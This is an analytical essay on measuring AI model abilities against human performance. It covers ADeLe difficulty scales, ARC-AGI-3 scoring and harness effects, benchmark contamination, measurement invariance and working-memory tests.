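A question can be demanding on one scale but not on another. In a classic psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A child taking the test has to work out that Sally will look in the basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

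They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on every scale. As a check, five of the authors rated a sample of questions amounting to 900 ratings, with three people on each, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index for which researchers usually consider 0.7 good. This shows that the model applies the rubrics much as their authors do, but not that people in general find a level 4 question harder than a level 3 one.

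To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions rated no higher on any other scale, plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, scored 4.3 on natural science and got 62% of those questions right. If the benchmark had contained many more questions at level 5, that percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the ability estimate would still have been 4.3.

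The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, considers this a major advantage over factor analysis, whose factors can change with the sample of models. The team also contrasts its method with the OECD's AI capability scales, on which experts assign levels to AI systems without deriving them from test results. But version 1.0 of ADeLe dates from early 2025 and covers only text, and the team is calling for newer versions that can keep up with stronger models.

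Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb to relate the levels to human ability. They matched the knowledge levels roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From statistics on how many people reach each stage, they judged that about one person in 10 solves a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and so on by factors of ten. They then extended the rule to all the other scales, although the education statistics provide no evidence that the ability to understand other minds, for example, becomes rarer at the same rate.

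### Tying the levels to the world population

Romero and colleagues set out to replace this rule of thumb with data. They collected questions for which researchers already knew the human success rate:

- mathematics, reading and science questions from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, and from TIMSS, an international test of younger pupils;
- 25 reasoning questions from ICAR, a free set of cognitive tests that people around the world have taken online;
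- 13 questions from the UK Biobank health study, which 168,415 adults answered under a two-minute limit;
- 401 questions from ReliabilityBench, which 189 residents of the US and UK answered.

They kept only questions in text, and a language model rated each one on the ADeLe scales.

None of these groups resembles the world population, so Romero and colleagues used five language models to convert the success rates into worldwide estimates. In one PISA question, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his pace and a formula, and 19% solved it. Each model receives the question, the right answer, the 19% and a description of the pupils, then estimates what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and similar factors.

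The question's level is *L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the estimated share and the base *B* is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If a model estimated that 8% of the world could solve the walking problem, the problem's level would be about 1.1 with a base of 10 and 1.6 with a base of 5.1.

The formula describes the questions rather than the people answering them. If 1% of people solve the questions at some level, it may be the same 1% every time, or everyone may have a 1% chance on each question. A machine that solves half of these questions outscores nearly 99% of people in the first case and practically everyone in the second. Individual people's scores are needed to tell the two cases apart.

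To find the base for each scale, Romero and colleagues next took the questions for which that scale was the main demand, averaged their estimated difficulty at each rubric level, and fitted a straight line through the averages. The fitted bases ranged from 1.3 to 32, whereas under the rule of thumb every base would have been 10.

| Scale | Fitted base | People who solve a level-3 question, from the base alone | The same, from the whole fitted line |
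|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 310 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 270 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 56 |

The same level can therefore be much rarer among people for one ability than for another. Suppose that a machine reaches level 3 for knowledge and level 2.5 for attention, which is part of raw capacity. Its knowledge level is higher, but its attention is more exceptional because, based on the bases for the two abilities, about one person in 133 solves questions at its knowledge level and only one in 1,200 at its attention level.

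The last two columns differ because the formula assumes that everyone solves a question at level 0, while the fitted lines start at other values. Including these starting values shrinks the gap between attention and knowledge at level 3 from a factor of 37 to a factor of about 9. The machine's attention is still rarer than its knowledge, but the exact figures are not very reliable because each line is fitted to at most five averages, and school tests contain few questions that only one person in thousands can solve.

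The method failed for social cognition. The fitted line sloped downward, as if people found questions easier when the rubric rated them as harder. Such a slope gives a base below 1, and the formula would predict that more than 100% of people succeed. Romero and colleagues suspect that they had too few questions at levels 3 and 4. ADeLe has no scale for switching. Of the four abilities, only accessible knowledge and parts of raw capacity have a scale tied to human success rates, so a full ability profile still has to rely on percentiles.

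### Whether language models can stand in for the missing people

Nobody has tested a random sample of the world population on these questions, so Romero and colleagues checked the extrapolation on a smaller problem. They gave the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the same test.

On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by three to four percentage points on average, about half the 6.8-point error from using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate. On TIMSS, where the subgroups were countries, the models' average errors were 12 to 16 points, and using the country's own rate without extrapolating gave 12.9. Two of the five models did slightly better than that and three did worse. The models' estimates also ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately than the countries' own rates did.

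The TIMSS result matters more because going from one country to many is closer to the real task of estimating for the whole world. That task is harder still, since the world population includes adults who left school decades ago and people who never attended. The five models' estimates for the world population also differ. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the test-takers' actual success rates by an average of 17 percentage points, and Grok 3's by 34. The two models' estimates must therefore differ from each other by at least about 17 points on average, and there are no data to show which are closer to the world population's true success rates.

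One objection is that the models learned about humanity from text in which some populations appear far more than others. Romero and colleagues raise this themselves, and their TIMSS results support it. The models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 in one cluster of countries, which included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, but at only 0.02 in another, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, rather than at random. This still limits the method, because most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries where it works best.

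Models also tend to misjudge what people find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and US college admission exams. On average, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.28 with the difficulty for real students, and the more advanced models overestimated the students' ability. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result from Brazil, where ten models underestimated the difficulty of a national achievement test with 1,031 questions.

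Unlike Romero and colleagues' models, these models had no human success rates to start from, so their errors are probably larger. But if they err in the same direction, the estimates of *p* are too high and the levels too low, and a machine's performance will look more common among humans than it is.

Romero and colleagues answer that any unit of measurement begins with a somewhat arbitrary reference. People could define a foot as the length of the average human foot and then measure everything with it, including feet. This is a good defence of using the scale to compare two machines on one ability, or a machine with a group of people who answered the same questions, since an error in the unit affects both sides equally. It doesn't justify comparing a machine's knowledge with its attention, because each scale has its own base and its own error. Nor does it support a claim such as "only one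 person in 4,900 could do this", which requires counting how many people can.

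## Testing machines and people under the same conditions

Even when evaluators have chosen the right people, whether a model outperforms them can depend on how each side takes the test. In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out a list of digits and a person repeats as many as possible from memory, typically about seven. A language model still has the whole list in its input when it answers, so it can copy a hundred digits without remembering any, as a person could if they had the list on paper.

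Evaluators should match the conditions where they can and declare the differences where they can't. The main conditions are:

- instructions: what each side knows about the goal, the rules and the scoring;
- practice: how many trial runs each side gets, and whether second attempts count;
- memory between steps: what each side can recall or look up from earlier in the test;
- tools: paper, calculators, web search, or the ability to write and run code;
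- input format: whether the questions arrive as pictures, sound or text, and how the answers go back;
- time and cost: how long a person may take, and how much computing a model may use;
- earlier exposure: whether either side has met the questions, or close copies of them, before.

Identical conditions aren't always fair. In Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, text made pattern puzzles harder for people and easier for models, so giving both the text version would favour the models. For a test of reasoning, it makes more sense to give each side the format it reads most easily and to report the difference. For a test of social perception, interpreting the picture is part of the ability, so both sides should receive the picture.

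### ARC-AGI-3 and its human testers

ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, consists of 135 puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the design. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game's first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols to test reasoning about new problems, a part of raw capacity, rather than knowledge.

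The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They came for 90 minutes, received at least $115 plus $5 for each game they solved, and got through about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game. The foundation asked them to stop after 20 minutes and set a hard limit of 30. Around ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

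As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on this rule and doesn't describe the typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and testers completed every level in only 145 of those attempts (42%). All ten testers who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

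Human testers and models received the same short prompt and the same information about the available moves, and neither was told that this was an ARC Prize test. People saw coloured squares, while models received each frame as text. Memory also differed, and this mattered far more than the input format.

### Scoring by efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't simply count the levels a model completes. For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline *h*, a number of moves, by the number of moves the model took, *a*, and squares the result:

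score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 100, it scores 0.1², or 1%. With a baseline of 20, the same 100 moves would score 4%, so doubling the baseline quadruples the score. In practice, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline. With a baseline of 10, the model would be stopped at 50 moves and score zero, but with a baseline of 20 it would finish on its last permitted move.

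The foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error, and it gives later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 6 out of 15, or 40%. A model that completes all five levels but needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%. Without the squaring, the second model would lead 50% to 40%. Someone who wants to know which model can solve the games would rank the second higher, while someone interested in how quickly a model learns might prefer the first.

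At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best tester's run. Every level had a second-best run, because at least two people had completed every game, and a single freak performance couldn't set the standard. But ARC Prize found that luck still had too much influence. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing where it led, and a wrong guess made the lowest move count impossible however well they played afterwards.

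The foundation therefore moved the baseline to the median player. It also began giving credit for beating the baseline by up to 15%, so that one slow level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI, but the effect on a single level can be large. If the second-best tester needs 10 moves and the median tester needs 20, a model that needs 20 now scores 100% on that level instead of 25%.

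"Median" here means the median of those who completed the level. If four out of ten testers complete it, the foundation uses the third-best of the four, so seven of the ten did worse than the human standard. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the testers' game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A machine that scores 50% could therefore be slightly ahead of the average tester but only halfway to the official human standard.

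### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish. When it launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how fast scores rose after that. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the figures the foundation released on 4 December for both harnesses.

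| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

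GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest when each model runs on its provider's own harness, but Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest when they all run on the standard one. The choice of harness also affects how the models compare with people. If the average tester would also score about 48% on the semi-private games, Gemini 4 Argon roughly matches that tester on the standard harness and scores far higher on its provider's.

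Scores over time are not perfectly comparable either, because ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt partway through to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward. But this change can hardly explain a rise from 0.5% to 81.2%.

Scores can also depend on how much a model reasons before each move. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the standard harness, scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 38.6% at "medium" and 17.5% at "low". With the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. At "medium", the choice of harness therefore determines whether the model scores below the average tester or far above. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences, such as between 98.6% and 99.9%, may be due to chance.

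The model's best run on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. Human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. On a person's budget, the model would have had to stop after spending less than 3% of what it used. ARC Prize caps each run at $10,000 under its testing policy, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs it published cost more. Any claim that the model surpasses people at these games therefore describes what it can do when cost hardly matters.

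### What the two harnesses keep in memory

Models such as GPT-6 Astra write out private reasoning before they act. The standard harness discards this reasoning after every move, leaving the model with a record of the game and any notes it wrote. Bigio and Sanders report that the version they examined in July also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

The provider's harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. The title of OpenAI's article refers to these two settings, which the company also uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had to work out the game from scratch at every move. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as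 much text.

GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score, 38.3%, was widely compared with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, as in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But GPT-5.6 Sol earned its score on the public games and Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. With the same standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies' models may create a parity problem, but that he considers this acceptable as long as the settings and cost are clearly reported.

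ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes models easier to compare, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also argues that a system with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Finally, it wants to avoid measuring the ingenuity of the engineers who build a harness.

The argument for using the provider's harness is that it tests the model as its developers trained it and as customers use it. A shared interface can also handicap one model more than another. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 17 points lower on the standard harness than on its own, GPT-6.2 Astra 30 points lower and Gemini 4 Argon 48 points lower. These differences may reflect how each company trained its model to handle memory more than how well the models reason.

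For a comparison with people, the provider's harness seems fairer. The testers in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person under the conditions of the standard harness would lose their memory after each move and have only a notebook. The two settings are also general and contain no hints about the games. The main objection is that ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the harness retains, so outsiders can't check what the model carries forward. A model may also remember its own reasoning far better than a person does, but that is an advantage in raw capacity, so a test of raw capacity should count it.

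### Testing a model or a whole system

Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model search its past moves by writing and running code. On a variant of one public game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and at first it kept the harnesses off its official leaderboard.

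The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The Duke team had targeted three other games, so its harness reached 97.1% on a game it was not built for. Only two out of 14 people solved the game on which the harness failed, so it may have failed because the game was hard rather than because it was new. The example does show that Opus 4.6 could read the frames well enough to play, since with the right support it nearly matched the human baseline on a game where it otherwise scored nothing.

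Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the harness scored 99% on the public games. Whenever Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, the team reran the game with Fable 5 and kept the higher score.

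People had only one attempt at each game. Suppose a system scores either 100 or 60 on each game, with equal probability, so that its average is 80. If it may replay once every game on which it scored 60 and keep the better result, its average rises to 90 even though it plays no better.

It is still legitimate to test a whole system, because an employer deciding whether to use AI for a job cares about what the model, its memory and its tools can do together. But the result applies only to that combination. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote a separate program for each game, and for one maze it wrote different modules for navigation, combat and moving guards. ARC Prize attributes that performance to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Evaluators could test whether the tools make the difference by giving them to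 people as well, though few members of the public would know how to use a code interpreter.

The line between a model and its harness also changes over time. Outside researchers first got GPT-3 to reason step by step by prompting it, and OpenAI later trained its own models to do so. Developers can build what a harness does into a later model, and the same capability then counts as the model's own.

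### Earlier exposure to the questions

Like a person who has already seen the answers to an exam, a model can get a high score without understanding the subject if the test questions appear in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test unaided but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It will score about 68%. If people average 65%, the model will appear to surpass them, although it would have scored below them without contamination.

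Keeping the questions secret prevents simple memorisation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that this is why the foundation reports leading scores only on unpublished tasks. But secrecy is not enough if the hidden tasks closely resemble public ones. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The model then takes the real test with far more practice than any person who takes it.

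The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. Those benchmarks store colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although nothing in the prompt mentioned the benchmark or explained the code. The model had evidently seen such tasks before, but this doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score.

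For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and based the hidden ones on largely different mechanics. It also tried to make every game new, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. The semi-private games have to pass through the AI companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time.

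The foundation also watches the gap between scores on the public and hidden games, since a shrinking gap could indicate leaks. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, but the foundation calls the public games easier in *ARC-AGI-3* and harder in its testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which suggests that the public games were easier, at least for that model. When nearly every leading model scores above 97% with its own harness, scores are too close to the maximum for the gap to be informative.

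### Whether the test measures the same thing in machines

Even with matching conditions and no contamination, a machine and a person with the same score may not have the same ability. Psychologists face this problem when they compare people from different countries or age groups. A test is "measurement invariant" if people with equal ability can expect equal scores whichever group they belong to. Without invariance, a difference in scores may come from the test rather than from a difference in ability.

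Suppose people score 40 on a reasoning test, plus 10 points for every unit of reasoning ability. Machines also gain 10 points per unit but start from 55, because they have practised the format. A machine with one unit of ability then scores 65 and a person with two units scores 60, so the machine scores higher despite having less of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

To check for invariance, psychologists compare how the scores on several tests are related in each group. They first check whether the same tests cluster together, then whether each test has the same loading on its factor, and finally whether equal ability leads to equal scores. A percentile compares score levels, so it is valid only if all three hold. Machines may not pass the first check. HellaSwag, which Ilić and Gignac classed as a test of fluid reasoning, behaved more like a knowledge test among their models.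 This evidence is only suggestive, since they had no scores from people on the same tests.

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) examines how people and machines arrive at their scores. People recruited online and three AI agents, which ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. The analysis covered 97 people and 50 runs of each agent. The people and agents used the same web pages, but the agents saw them as a series of screenshots.

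On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. Rmus and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people from agents by how they had done each task. Its features included whether a player repeated a choice after winning, which items in a list someone forgot, and how long someone stuck to an outdated rule. Given a random person and a random agent run on one of these 13 tasks, the classifier would rate the person as more likely to be human 88% of the time, on average. A classifier given only the scores would do so 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

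In one task, for example, people and agents had to click on every square of a picture that contained a certain object, as in the checks that websites use to block bots. They were equally accurate but clicked in different orders. This difference may be superficial, because an agent that lists the squares row by row could recognise the objects in the same way as a person who clicks on the most obvious one first.

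Other differences matter more for measurement. If people lose points on a memory test because they forget the middle of a list, and an agent loses the same number because it misreads the screen, their equal scores don't mean their memories are equally good. Reading the screen more accurately would raise the agent's score without changing its memory. Many of the tasks on which agents did worse than people involved continuous motion, such as judging which way a figure is walking. Rmus and colleagues think the use of screenshots probably caused these gaps, and expect them to shrink as models get better at handling video.

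The tasks had at most ten trials each, so a failure to find a difference in scores could reflect noisy data. But on the 13 matched tasks, the typical gap between the average scores was only 0.08 standard deviations, which suggests that the matches are real, at least at the level of averages.

Requiring a machine to work as people do before comparing them would be too strict. DeepMind's protocol deliberately judges systems by what they accomplish, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic however it gets its answers. The requirement would not solve the problem either, because developers can train a model to imitate human habits. Rmus and colleagues trained open models directly on measures of how people behave on three of the tasks. On average, the models' behaviour then differed from people's by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the three commercial agents.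 The difference was 0.66 on a task the models had not been trained for, so they had largely learned to look human on particular tests.

Evaluators would learn more by checking whether a score predicts the same things in people and machines. Someone who quickly works out an unfamiliar puzzle game will probably also learn unfamiliar office software faster than most people. To test whether this holds for models, evaluators could give both groups the games and the software, then compare people and models with equal scores on the games. If the models did worse on the software, the game scores would overstate their ability to learn. ARC Prize doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on its games as proof of AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, while much of what people have to learn has neither.

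## Measuring raw capacity

Comparisons of raw capacity often confuse three things: how much computing the hardware does; how much a mind can hold and work on at once, and how quickly; and how well it reasons about new problems. Hardware is the easiest to measure but the least informative about ability.

### Computing power and the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) predicted that in the 2020s cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain. He started from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large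 as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain works like the retina. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that when he earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, his estimate was ten times smaller.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. One method multiplies the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, by the 1 to 100 arithmetic operations a computer might need to reproduce the effect of each. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts the probability that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. Simulating the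 brain itself would take more than matching what it can do. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites figures from 10¹⁸, for a network of spiking neurons, to 10²⁵, for a simulation that includes the brain's metabolism.

In 2020, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second. If an instruction counts as one operation, that speed matches Moravec's estimate for the brain. It is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate and a ten-thousandth of the lowest estimate for simulating a brain.

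Even an exact figure for the brain would not measure a machine's ability. An untrained model performs as many operations per second as a trained one, but its answers are worthless. Carlsmith's estimates therefore apply only if someone has the right software, and producing it can take far more computing than running it. One image classifier he mentions used about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and 10¹⁹ to train. Memory can also be the limit. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store his brain simulation's 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so he regenerated its anatomy at every time step.

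The ARC Prize contest shows how much difference software makes. Entrants run their systems offline, on limited hardware, on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The best system of 2025 solved 24% of them for $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, and the best system of 2026 solved 91.25%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard using four L4 graphics chips for twelve hours. Nvidia had been selling that chip since 2023, but systems running on it did poorly on these puzzles until people wrote better software.

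### Working memory and the context window

Working memory holds information while a person uses it. A digit-span test mainly measures how much people can hold. An n-back test also measures how well they update what they hold. They see letters one at a time and press a key whenever the current letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, T, R, T, they should press at the third, fourth and sixth letters. After each letter, they have to drop an old one and shift the rest.

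Both tests are hard for people because the earlier items disappear. For a language model, these items stay in the context window, the text the model can read at once, which holds hundreds of thousands of words in leading models. A model's digit span therefore measures little more than the size of this window. Doubling the window would double the length of the longest list the model could copy, but it wouldn't make the model any better at using what it reads.

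An n-back score is somewhat more informative, because the model still has to find the right place in the sequence. Haznitrama and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's n-back capacity was similar to people's. A chat model normally receives the whole conversation at each turn, so lack of storage can't easily explain this limit.

They also gave ten models questions and reading passages one word per turn. Every model had received all the words by the time it answered, yet the scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.94 out of 1. A useful memory test for machines therefore has to measure how well they use the information they are given. *A Definition of AGI* includes such tasks, including updating a short list of digits after a series of operations, and extends them to sounds, pictures and long videos. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 points for working memory, and GPT-4 scored 2.

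### Searching for tokens in boxes

In Haznitrama and colleagues' search task, the easy version has eight boxes, one of which hides a token. When the player finds it, it moves to a box that has not held it before, until it has been in all eight. The hard version has twelve boxes and two tokens, so the player has to make 24 finds. The score is

score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

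A player makes an avoidable error by opening a box that can no longer contain a token, reopening one already found empty, or choosing one that doesn't exist. A player who finds all eight tokens in 25 guesses, five of them avoidable errors, scores 1 × (1 − 5/25) = 0.80.

The eleven human players were aged 18 to 29 and could not take notes. Seeing the history of their moves, which the models always had, raised their average across all versions from 0.900 to 0.981. On the hard version, the averages were:

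| Format | People, unaided | People, history shown | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.838 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pictures | 0.891 | 0.957 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| Pictures and text | 0.845 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.963 |

GPT-5 scores well below people when given only pictures and above them when given text. With both, Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than unaided people but slightly lower than people who can see the history. These comparisons rest on three runs per model, and Gemini 3 Pro's picture scores varied widely between runs.

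GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text added no information about the state of the game. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to hold information, while models struggle to use information they already have.

GPT-5 struggled partly because it misread the pictures. On the hard picture version, it made about 38 avoidable errors per run. In about 13 of them, it tried to open boxes that didn't exist. In the other 25 or so, it opened boxes it should have ruled out. This second kind of error fits the conclusion better, although misreading a picture could cause it too.

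The text version gives cleaner evidence, since the models have no picture to misread. Haznitrama and colleagues gave eight models automatic notes that restated which boxes were open and which had held a token. The models' average on the hard version rose from 0.81 to 0.89, about as large a gain as people got from seeing the history. The effect of the notes was not statistically significant, but a test with eight models could have detected only a large or very consistent effect. Two weak models from the Chinese company Z.ai gained most, rising from 0.54 to 0.85 and from 0.57 to 0.80. Both already had the full record in their input, but they did better when the notes stated what it implied.

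These models date from 2025. Two of them already had perfect scores on the hard text version, so evaluators would need more boxes or more tokens to measure newer models.

### Pattern puzzles in pictures and text

The pattern puzzles in the same study are Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning about new problems. The test-taker works out the rules for the rows and columns of a nine-cell grid and uses them to fill in the last cell. In Haznitrama and colleagues' text version, each cell contains a string of characters. For example, the strings might get two characters longer at each step to the right, while every string in the last column starts with a digit. Test-takers either choose from eight options or write the missing string themselves.

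| Format | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, eight options | 0.814 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Text, eight options | 0.430 | 0.540 | 0.560 | 0.690 |
| Text, written answer | 0.444 | 0.605 | 0.385 | 0.555 |

People did far better on pictures than on text, and all three models did the reverse. Grok 4 Fast did no better than chance (0.125) on the pictures but had the highest score in the table on the multiple-choice text. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than people when it could choose an answer but lower when it had to write one.

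The human scores are less reliable than the models'. The human picture score comes from an earlier study with different participants. Only nine people took the text puzzles, and there were just 15 puzzles in each format, so the 95% confidence interval for their multiple-choice average runs from about 0.30 to 0.56. GPT-5's lead over people in the multiple-choice row could be due to chance, but Grok 4 Fast's probably isn't.

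The text puzzles are also not translations of the picture puzzles. Some require counting vowels or capital letters, which may be more tedious for people than comparing shapes. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure the same ability, because fluid reasoning by definition doesn't depend on format. But even under that definition, one set of puzzles may measure the ability better than the other. It is safer to conclude that models from 2025 were much worse than people at these picture puzzles than to conclude that they reasoned better in text.

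Among six models, scores on the picture matrices correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the two tests measure something in common. Much of the correlation comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest on both tests. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.65, and five models are too few to establish a link.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the human average

Each task in ARC-AGI-2 typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. One task requires cropping the grid to a framed area, resizing the coloured objects and fitting each into a hole of the same shape. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain that they combined several rules in a task so that a program could not find the answer by trying every simple rule in turn.

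The best models scored 3% in May 2025. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. The test set has 120 tasks, so GPT-6.2's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is two or three tasks, too few to show which model reasons better.

These models are far ahead of the average person who took the test, but for weaker models the result depends on how that average is calculated. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public, who solved 62% of the grids they attempted. That figure includes puzzles that the designers later rejected. The average success rate on the tasks they kept was 75%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, points out that the easier public training tasks probably dominate this higher figure. It estimates from a chart in the original paper that people solved 53% or less of the tasks in the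 set that models take. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 61.8% in October 2026, which is above the 53% estimate but below the 62% and 75% averages.

The 53% figure is the most relevant of the three because it concerns the same tasks, but it probably understates what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a task for more than five seconds. The testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they had an incentive to skip hard ones. They would probably have solved more if they had been given a fixed set of tasks and time to try each one.

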